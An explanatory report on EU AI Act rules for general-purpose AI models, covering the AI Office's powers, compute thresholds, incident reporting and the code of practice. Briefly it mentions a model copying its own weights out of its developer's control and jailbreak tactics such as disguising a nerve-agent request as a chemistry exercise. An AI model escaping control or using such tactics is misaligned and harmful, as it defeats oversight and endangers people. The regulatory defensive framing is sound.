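# The EU AI Office's access to American frontier AI models and the dispute over its authority

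## What is the AI Office, and why do EU rules apply to American models?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The Office works under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the Office, has had the power to demand information from the models' developers, evaluate the models, require changes to them and impose fines.

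The leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American companies facing a European regulator. Their relations with the Commission were tense even before the new powers took effect, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### The AI Act and its two objects

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Most of its articles concern AI systems, meaning finished products and services. These articles ban some practices, such as using AI to manipulate people in harmful ways, set requirements for systems classed as high-risk, and require chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. Chapter V instead places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, whatever products the models end up in. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy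 and publish a summary of the training content. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm.

The difference between a model and a system matters throughout the law. A model is the trained network, and a system is what somebody builds around it, with an interface, instructions and perhaps a search tool. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around a GPT model. When a developer puts its own model into a product and sells that product in the EU, it has to meet the rules for both models and systems.

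Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models still began on the original date.

### A department of the Commission

The European Commission set up the Office while the AI Act was still awaiting adoption, so that preparations could start. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February 2024. The decision placed the Office inside the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission department for digital policy, and under that department's annual management plan. The Office's tasks included developing tests for the capabilities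 of general-purpose models, investigating possible infringements, and helping to prepare the Commission's decisions.

By law, the Commission holds the powers over general-purpose models and leaves the AI Office to exercise them day to day. The Office is not an independent agency like those that many countries have for data protection or competition. The Commission would decide whether to fine an American developer, and it also negotiates trade with the United States on the EU's behalf.

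The Office also promotes the use of AI in Europe. The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists six units and two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs. Two units, "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance", have names that suggest supervision. The other four deal with robotics and research excellence, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health and life science.

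### Why models have one supervisor and most systems have many

National authorities supervise most AI products, but the European Commission has exclusive competence to supervise general-purpose models, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines also explain how models differ: a single model can go into many different products, whose makers depend on its developer to understand what it can do. If national authorities supervised models, up to 27 of them could ask the same company for the same documents and then reach different conclusions about the same model.

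Suppose a Spanish company builds a travel-booking assistant on a model from OpenAI. The Spanish authority supervises the assistant, and the AI Office supervises the model. If OpenAI offers its own assistant, built on its own model, the AI Office supervises both.

That last rule became broader in 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, makes the Office the sole supervisor of any AI system built on a model from the same provider or another company in the same group. The Office also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, as designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. The recitals cite coherence, effectiveness and the reach of such systems as reasons. Exceptions include AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law and certain systems of police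 forces, border authorities and financial institutions. A separate body, the European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees AI used by the EU's own institutions, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### How a company in San Francisco comes under the law

Three definitions decide whether Chapter V applies to a company.

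A *general-purpose AI model* is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. That definition is hard to measure against, so the Commission's guidelines add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations) and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from written prompts. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even at ten times that amount of computation, because its range of tasks is too narrow. At 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the first threshold, the Act presumes that a model carries *systemic risk*, which brings the extra duties on large-scale harm.

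A *provider* is a person, company or public body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark.

*Placing on the market* means making a model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. The guidelines give nine examples, including a download from a public repository, a cloud service, a phone app, a chatbot on a website, and an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The ninth example is a company using the model only internally, but for processes that are essential to a service it sells or that affect people's rights in the EU.

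Under *Article 2*, point 1(a), the EU AI Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" or outside it. If a company in San Francisco trains a language model and sells API access to customers in Paris under its own name, it has placed the model on the EU market and is a provider. Chapter V then applies to it just as it would to a company in Paris, wherever its offices and servers are.

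Article 2 applies more broadly to AI systems than to models. The Act covers a foreign company that provides or uses an AI system even if only the system's output is used in the EU. Article 2 has no such clause for models, so a developer that keeps its model off the EU market has no duties under Chapter V.

Even if an American developer supplies a model only to another American company, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market once that company sells a product containing it in Europe. The original developer is then the model's provider, unless it has excluded European distribution "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the company selling the product becomes the provider. The provider's duties also do not usually pass to a European firm that adapts an American model. Under the guidelines, the firm becomes a provider in its own right only if it changes the model significantly,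 and the suggested yardstick is an adaptation that uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The Commission expects few adaptations to reach that level at present.

These interpretations could change. The guidelines explain how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

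Article 2 also exempts models made solely for scientific research, and AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. Research, testing and development before a model reaches the market are exempt too, which matters a good deal for unreleased models.

### The representative inside the EU

Article 54 of the EU AI Act is meant to make it easier for regulators in Brussels to get documents from companies outside the EU, such as those in California. Before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, a provider from outside the EU must appoint, in writing, an *authorised representative* established in the EU. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, and keeps a copy of that documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model's release. It also supplies further information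 when the AI Office makes a reasoned request, and the Office can write to it instead of the provider.

If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. Providers of free and open-source models don't need a representative unless their models carry systemic risk.

The arrangement means that one set of documents on each such model should already be within the EU's jurisdiction, but Article 54 does not require the representative to hold a copy of the model itself.

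### The timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply in stages. The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, though the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It could already decide which models carry systemic risk, and it expected developers training or planning such a model to notify it within two weeks of the duties taking effect. The Commission's powers to request information, evaluate models, require measures and impose fines began on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

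Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, the main stage of training in which it acquires its general abilities, and treats everything the same provider later develops from that run as the same model. A new release built on an older model's run may therefore also have until August 2027. Outsiders often cannot tell which releases these are, because developers seldom publish which run a release was built on.

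### Four things called "access"

News reports and official statements use the word "access" for several different things. In *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, Borak (2026) wrote for the news service MLex that the AI Office would be able to access AI models, which could mean anything from sending a model questions to copying it. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), from the American law firm Wilson Sonsini, is more precise, listing requests for documents separately from access to models for evaluation. It helps to distinguish four meanings.

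The Office can learn about a model by reading documents from its developer, without access to the model itself. On 29 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, one group of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. What the Office learns depends on how complete and honest the answers are, though a company that gives false answers risks a fine.

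To *test a model through an interface*, the Office, or an expert working for it, sends the model prompts and studies the replies. For example, an evaluator might use an API to ask the model several hundred questions about making a pathogen and count how often it gives usable help. The model stays on the developer's servers. According to the briefing on Mondaq, the Office can evaluate a model when documents have not given it enough information.

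*Inspecting weights, code or infrastructure.* The weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model without its developer. The 2026 amendment lets officials enter a company's premises, though only within the EU, and examine and copy its data. They could, for example, visit a data centre in Ireland to investigate an American company's chatbot. This power covers the AI systems under the Office's supervision but not models as such.

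One kind of access is *using a model as a customer*, as a bank in Frankfurt does when it pays for an API, or a person does with a chatbot subscription. Customers have no right to internal documents or to a version without safety filters, and a developer or a government can take their access away. In June 2026 a US government order, the export-control directive, made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its strongest models. Article 2 links customers' access to the regulator's. A model that no one in the EU has ever been able to use, directly or inside another product, is generally not on the EU market, so the AI Office has no provider from whom it could demand documents or a test.

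## What must developers document, test and report?

Article 53 of the AI Act places four duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Article 55 adds four more for providers whose models carry systemic risk, and Articles 51 and 52 determine which models those are. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 did not change any of these articles. The European Commission's consolidated texts of *Article 51*, *Article 52* and *Article 53* show no amendments, and a copy of *Article 55* checked against the official consolidated version includes a note that the article has not changed since its adoption.

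### Documents that every provider needs

| What the provider must prepare | Who receives it | Open-source models |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Exempt |
| Information for companies building on the model (Annex XII) | Those companies | Exempt |
| Copyright policy | Article 53 names no recipient | Required |
| Summary of training content | The public | Required |

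The exemptions for open-source models end if the model carries systemic risk.

The technical documentation describes how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. Annex XI requires it to include at least the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and number of parameters (the values set during training). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the provider must also record the computation used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. For models with systemic risk, a second part of the annex also requires a detailed account of the evaluations and their results. How much detail the provider must give is open to argument, because the annex requires the basic information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", as quoted in Prighter's *Annex XI*.

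Providers must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request, but they do not have to file it when they release a model. A national authority that needs it for its own work can request it through the Office, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Companies that build products on a model get a separate set of information. The Spanish company with the travel-booking assistant, for example, needs to know what the model does badly, and it has its own duties under the Act. Annex XII therefore covers the model's intended tasks, the provider's rules on acceptable use, the technical requirements for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. It does not cover computation or energy use. The provider must offer this information without being asked, though it may protect its trade secrets. A company that believes the provider has broken the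 Act can complain to the AI Office.

Developers must have a copyright policy to detect and respect opt-outs under EU law. A 2019 directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse text and data, unless the rights holder has reserved that use, for instance with a machine-readable notice on a newspaper's website. The policy is required for any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). A developer that collected its data and trained its model entirely in Oregon still needs one. One policy can cover all of a developer's models.

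### The public summary of training content

The Commission published a form for the fourth document in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage of training and all kinds of data, with or without copyright. The required detail depends on where the data came from:

- For public datasets, the provider names and links to each large one. "Large" means more than 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of content, such as text or images.
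- For material that the provider collected from websites, it names its crawlers (the programs that gather the pages), gives the dates, and lists the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- For data licensed from rights holders, the provider discloses only that such licences exist and which types of content they cover.
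- Other private datasets need a name only if the public already knows about them. Otherwise a general description is enough.
- For users' data, the provider states whether it trained on their conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and describes those services.
- For text or images generated by another AI model, it names that model if it is on the market.

Providers report the total amount of data only in broad ranges. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

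To protect trade secrets, the Commission left the exact mix of sources and the individual works out of the summary. A large newspaper may find its website in the list of domains, but a novelist generally cannot find out from the summary whether a particular book was in the training data. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer rights holders' questions about websites below the cut-off. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it does not examine the training data work by work.

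The provider must publish the summary by the time the model reaches the EU market. If it later trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. For models from before 2 August 2025, providers may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, but they must state and justify each gap.

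### Which models count as open source

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and information on its use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate licence above a certain number of users. A licence may include narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and do not discriminate.

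The model must also be free of charge, which rules out some indirect ways of making money from it. For example, the Commission counts a provider as making money from the model if users can reach it only through the provider's own website and see paid advertisements there. Optional paid support does not affect the exemption.

Even eligible providers need a copyright policy and a training summary, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data behind them.

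### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines systemic risk as risk that comes from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Such a risk significantly affects the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it can spread widely through the products built on them. The Act's recitals mention, for example, models that make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons.

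Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. Because this comparison is hard to make before a model exists, the Act also presumes that any model above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations has these capabilities. The Commission can change that threshold as technology develops.

The guidelines give a common formula for estimating the computation behind large language models:

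C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of six is a rule of thumb. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the network to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

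6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

The result is 3.6 times the threshold. The model would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 4.2 trillion tokens, just over a quarter of the way through training. A model with 8 billion parameters and the same training data would need only 7.2 × 10²³ operations. It would probably still count as a general-purpose model because it exceeds 10²³, but the presumption of systemic risk would not apply.

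The formula works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Other models use only some of their parameters for each token, so using the total number would give too high a figure. Providers can instead calculate the total number of operations from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. For example, 16,000 H100 chips, which the guidelines rate at a maximum of 989 trillion operations per second each, would perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in about 66 days at 40% of full speed. Either method is acceptable if the provider believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%.

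The total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data that is not public. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. If it uses a larger model's outputs to teach the new one, a technique called distillation, it can also leave out the computation used to train the larger model. A small model could therefore learn a good deal from a very large one and still stay below the threshold.

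People outside the company can rarely check the result. They may not know the number of parameters, and the public summary would report the 15 trillion tokens in this example only as more than 10 trillion.

### Notifying the Commission, and contesting the label

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's training computation before the main training run. The duty to notify can therefore arise well before release. In the notification, the provider gives this estimate and explains how it calculated the figure.

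The provider can argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it must supply evidence, such as actual or predicted benchmark results. The argument is most likely to succeed if the provider shows that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model could try this if the leading models at the time used far more computation and scored much higher. But it could not rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing a risk that still exists.

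The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but it can reverse the decision if the facts change or the provider's information turns out to be misleading. Before rejecting the arguments, it must show the provider a draft decision and hear its response.

The Commission can also apply the extra rules to a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of users and the tools that the model can use. A powerful distilled model could qualify, for example. The duties start when the Commission informs the provider. After six months, the provider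 can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notice. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine for the failure.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

### When a company that adapts a model takes on the duties

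If a company adapts the model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, the one-third yardstick for becoming a provider is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. By the same formula, the company would have to train the model on about 5 trillion more tokens to reach that level, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

Developers rarely disclose how much computation they used to train a model, so the guidelines set a substitute limit for companies that neither know the figure nor can estimate it. If the original model carries systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The company in this example would reach that limit after training on about 1.4 trillion tokens, so a company that does not know the original figure can become a provider much sooner than one that does. For other models, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations.

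The new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the adapted one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55. The Commission's reason is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such extensive retraining will change the risks.

### Testing, reducing risk and protecting the model

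Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised methods and up-to-date tools. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. A tester might disguise a request for nerve-agent instructions as a chemistry exercise, or split it into questions that look harmless on their own. The provider must document the tests and use them to find and reduce systemic risks. It can do this work itself or commission it. Article 92 separately empowers the AI Office to conduct its own model evaluations.

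Providers must also assess and reduce possible systemic risks "at Union level", whether these come from developing, selling or using the model. The guidelines describe this as continuous work from the start of the main training run until people stop using the model, with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before important decisions.

These provisions leave providers a lot of discretion. Article 55 does not list compulsory tests, require outside evaluators or set a threshold above which a risk is unacceptable. The code of practice turns the duties into more specific steps, and a provider that does not follow it must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission has also said it will take into account that outside evaluators' methods are still developing and may be inconsistent.

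Article 55 also requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, to prevent theft and misuse. This duty applies wherever the developer keeps the model, whether on servers in Texas or in Ireland. The article does not define "adequate", though the AI Office may consider whether a provider has followed recognised technical standards.

### What counts as a serious incident

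Providers of models with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents, and report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55 requires them to report "without undue delay" but does not set a deadline in days.

Under Article 3, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly" causes one of four outcomes:

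| Outcome in the definition | What remains unclear |
|---|---|
| "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" | How bad an injury must be, and whether psychological harm is enough |
| "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure" | Whether a long power cut counts if engineers eventually restore the supply |
| "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" | Whether any breach counts, since the word "serious" is missing |
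| "serious harm to property or the environment" | How large the damage must be |

The differences in severity are hard to reconcile. If hackers used a model to cut off a hospital's electricity for three days, the provider might argue that the disruption was not irreversible. The provider would still have to report the attack if patients died or suffered serious harm. A chatbot that unlawfully revealed one person's private details could meet the third condition without causing lasting damage.

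The definition includes harm caused "indirectly" but has no rule for when a model's contribution is too small to count. If someone follows a model's wrong advice about medicines and dies, the link is fairly close. It is weaker if a criminal uses the model to write one of many messages in a fraud that eventually bankrupts a victim. The definition is also not explicitly limited to harm inside the EU, so it is uncertain whether an American developer must report a death in Ohio involving a model that it also sells in Europe.

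Another problem is that the wording refers to AI systems, while Article 55 concerns models. The AI Office resolves this in the Commission's guidelines by applying the same four outcomes to a model's incidents and malfunctions. It also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights, or a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control. Under this reading, developers must report a stolen model even before anyone has used it to cause harm. Other near misses are not clearly covered. For example, if a model helps a user plan a biological attack and the police stop it in time, it's possible that none of the four outcomes has occurred.

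The only more detailed guidance covers another part of the Act. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, which expressly excluded the reporting duty for models with systemic risk. *AI Act incident notification*, a legal analysis of the rules for those systems, questions whether all member states can interpret the definition of a serious incident consistently. Inconsistent interpretation is less of a problem for models, because only the Commission enforces their providers' duties. But providers still have to decide what to report before the Commission or a court has settled what counts as a serious incident.

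Developers may also be slow to learn of an incident. A developer can often see the requests that reach its servers, but not what happens afterwards in a customer's product. If the Spanish travel assistant sent someone to a closed mountain road and the person died, the American developer might first hear of it from the Spanish company or the news. Article 55 requires the developer to report incidents, but does not require its customers to tell it what went wrong.

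## What does the code of practice add, and which developers signed it?

The code of practice supplies many of the details that Article 55 leaves open. Providers can choose to follow it to show that they meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55.

### How the code came about

The AI Office launched the drafting of the code in July 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts to lead it. More than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rights holders' groups and member states took part, according to the European Commission. The experts held three rounds of consultation and reviewed over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before providers' duties began to apply. The original target was May, according to the American law firm Paul, Weiss.

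The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, contained 18 commitments, 16 of them on systemic risk. The final code has 12 commitments, according to *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the Commission confirmed the code as an official compliance tool on 1 August 2025.

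The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters contain one commitment each and are meant for any provider of a general-purpose model. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for the technical documentation, and signatories generally have 14 days to answer requests for that documentation, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*. The copyright chapter commits signatories to write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and follow it.

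The other ten commitments make up the safety and security chapter, which concerns only models with systemic risk. Its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

### The safety framework and the model report

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for two main documents from each signatory, one on the company's general approach to risk and one on each model.

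The *Safety and Security Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. It covers the stages of development at which the company runs extra tests, the risk levels it defines, the safeguards for each level and the people responsible. The company must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest risk level they have reached so far. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. After release, it must review the framework at least once a year.

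The *Model Report* explains why the company considers a particular model safe enough to release. It includes the following information:

- how the company trained the model and what instructions it gives the model before a conversation starts (the system prompt)
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
- the safeguards and their known limitations
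- the company's plans for developing the model further over the next six months.

The AI Office can ask for more samples, which makes it easier to check whether the company has interpreted its test results fairly.

The company must provide the report by the time the model reaches the EU market. If the company is acting in good faith, the Office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, but the company must still promptly send its reasons for releasing the model. The company normally updates the reports on its most capable models every six months. Under the code, it does not have to wait for the Office to approve the report before releasing the model.

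The code lets a signatory black out parts of its report to the AI Office only if its country's national security laws require it. An American developer could therefore withhold information under US national security law and still follow the code. The public sees less than the Office does, because companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can also remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries.

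### Risk tiers and the decision to release

Every signatory must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to critical infrastructure or democratic processes.

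For each of the four risks, the company defines *systemic risk tiers*, levels based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. For biological weapons, a company might place a model in a low tier if it only repeats textbook facts, and in a higher one if it can guide a beginner through difficult laboratory work. The company describes the safeguards each tier requires. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and users can find ways around its safeguards.

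Signatories may develop, sell or use a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise they must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again. Each company decides what is acceptable and must justify its criteria to the AI Office. The code itself sets no risk tiers or maximum level of risk.

### When outsiders must test the model

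Before release, independent external evaluators must test the model in addition to the company's own staff. Samwald and colleagues allow two exceptions.

One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, such as a smaller version that scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks. The earlier model need not have gone through the code's assessment if it came out before the code was published. The other exception is for a company that cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It can still release the model, but it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

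Evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models and good information security. They must also be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company. The company gives them adequate access, computing power and time, with 20 business days as the suggested minimum for most evaluations. Where appropriate, it also gives them the model's written reasoning and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Without that version, an evaluator may learn only that the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, not how much it could help if someone disabled the refusals.

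The company must also give some outside evaluators free access after release, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. The company chooses these evaluators but must publish its selection criteria.

### How secure is secure enough?

The Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity, and the code makes this somewhat more specific. Each signatory must define which attackers its defences should stop. These must include at least insiders and criminal or other non-state groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. A signatory must also include foreign intelligence services if it expects them to attack, although the code does not name them.

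Signatories keep a register of every copy of an unreleased model's weights, encrypt the weights and limit who can access them. They check the backgrounds of staff with access, run models in isolated environments so that they cannot copy themselves elsewhere, and have testers try to break in. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download.

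### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Act requires reports "without undue delay". The code turns this into a number of days, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
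| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Exceptional circumstances can justify a later report. The deadlines apply even if the developer only has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model caused the incident. If hackers used a model to cut off a hospital's electricity and patients died, the developer would have ten days to report the deaths. It would have only two days if the damage to the power supply was also irreversible.

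The initial report covers what happened, who was harmed and how the model was involved. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of the resolution. The code also settles one of the doubts about the Act's definition by specifying that serious harm to health can be mental as well as physical.

### What a signature changes

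A company can sell a model in the EU without signing the code. Signing mainly changes how the company proves that it obeys the law. The European Commission says that, for signatories, it focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code. A company that declines to sign still has all its duties under the Act but must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with those in the code.

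The Commission has warned that companies that don't sign the code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office will know less about how they work. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

Under the code's safety chapter, following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the Act. Missing one of the code's deadlines does not in itself break the law. To fine a company that reported a death after 12 days, the Commission would have to show an infringement of the Act, such as undue delay.

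For the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, the Commission treated signatories that had not yet implemented the whole code as acting in good faith. Signatories can withdraw at any time. They can also sign only some chapters, but they lose the benefits for any chapter they leave out.

### Who signed, and why

The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, down from 28 in April. Eight lesser-known organisations were no longer listed and one had joined. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral remained. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was listed separately because it had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were absent.

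| Developer | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | No | No | Signed |
| Meta | No | No | No |

Mistral was the first leading developer to commit to the code, and OpenAI followed on 11 July 2025, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI described signing as part of its commitment to providing "capable, accessible, and secure AI models for Europeans", and argued that the code reinforced safety measures it had already adopted. Much of the announcement promoted OpenAI's business in Europe, including plans for data centres and work with governments. OpenAI also complained that regulation had too often received the most attention in Europe.

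Anthropic was the American company most favourable to the code. It wrote that the code advanced "the principles of transparency, safety and accountability", and that companies should have to document how they identify and reduce risks. It also wanted the rules to remain flexible, because developers were still working out how best to assess risks.

Google signed the code but had reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it said the final text was better than the first version but warned that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe. It was particularly concerned about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

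Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had not finished reading the documents when he said the company wanted "to find a way to be supportive" and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to The Star's *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). Microsoft signed within two weeks, as MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) confirmed. Amazon and Mistral do not appear to have explained their decisions in as much detail.

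xAI said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions an overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*). Meta had still not signed in late July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The US administration also opposed the code and accused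 the Commission of forcing American companies to sign it.

### Does the code go beyond the Act?

The Commission rejects Meta's charge, saying the code only helps providers meet existing obligations, "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". The articles behind the commitments support this claim only in part.

Article 53 of the Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law and respecting opt-outs, including through "state-of-the-art technologies". The code's main copyright commitment repeats this almost word for word, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* shows. It adds that signatories must keep the policy up to date and implement it, though a policy that a company never applied would hardly satisfy the Act.

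The code's incident deadlines are more specific than Article 55, but any regulator enforcing the article's duty to report "without undue delay" would eventually have to decide what counts as undue. The inclusion of cybersecurity breaches is harder to justify from the Act's text alone, because its definition of a serious incident does not mention them. The Commission's guidelines, however, also include them.

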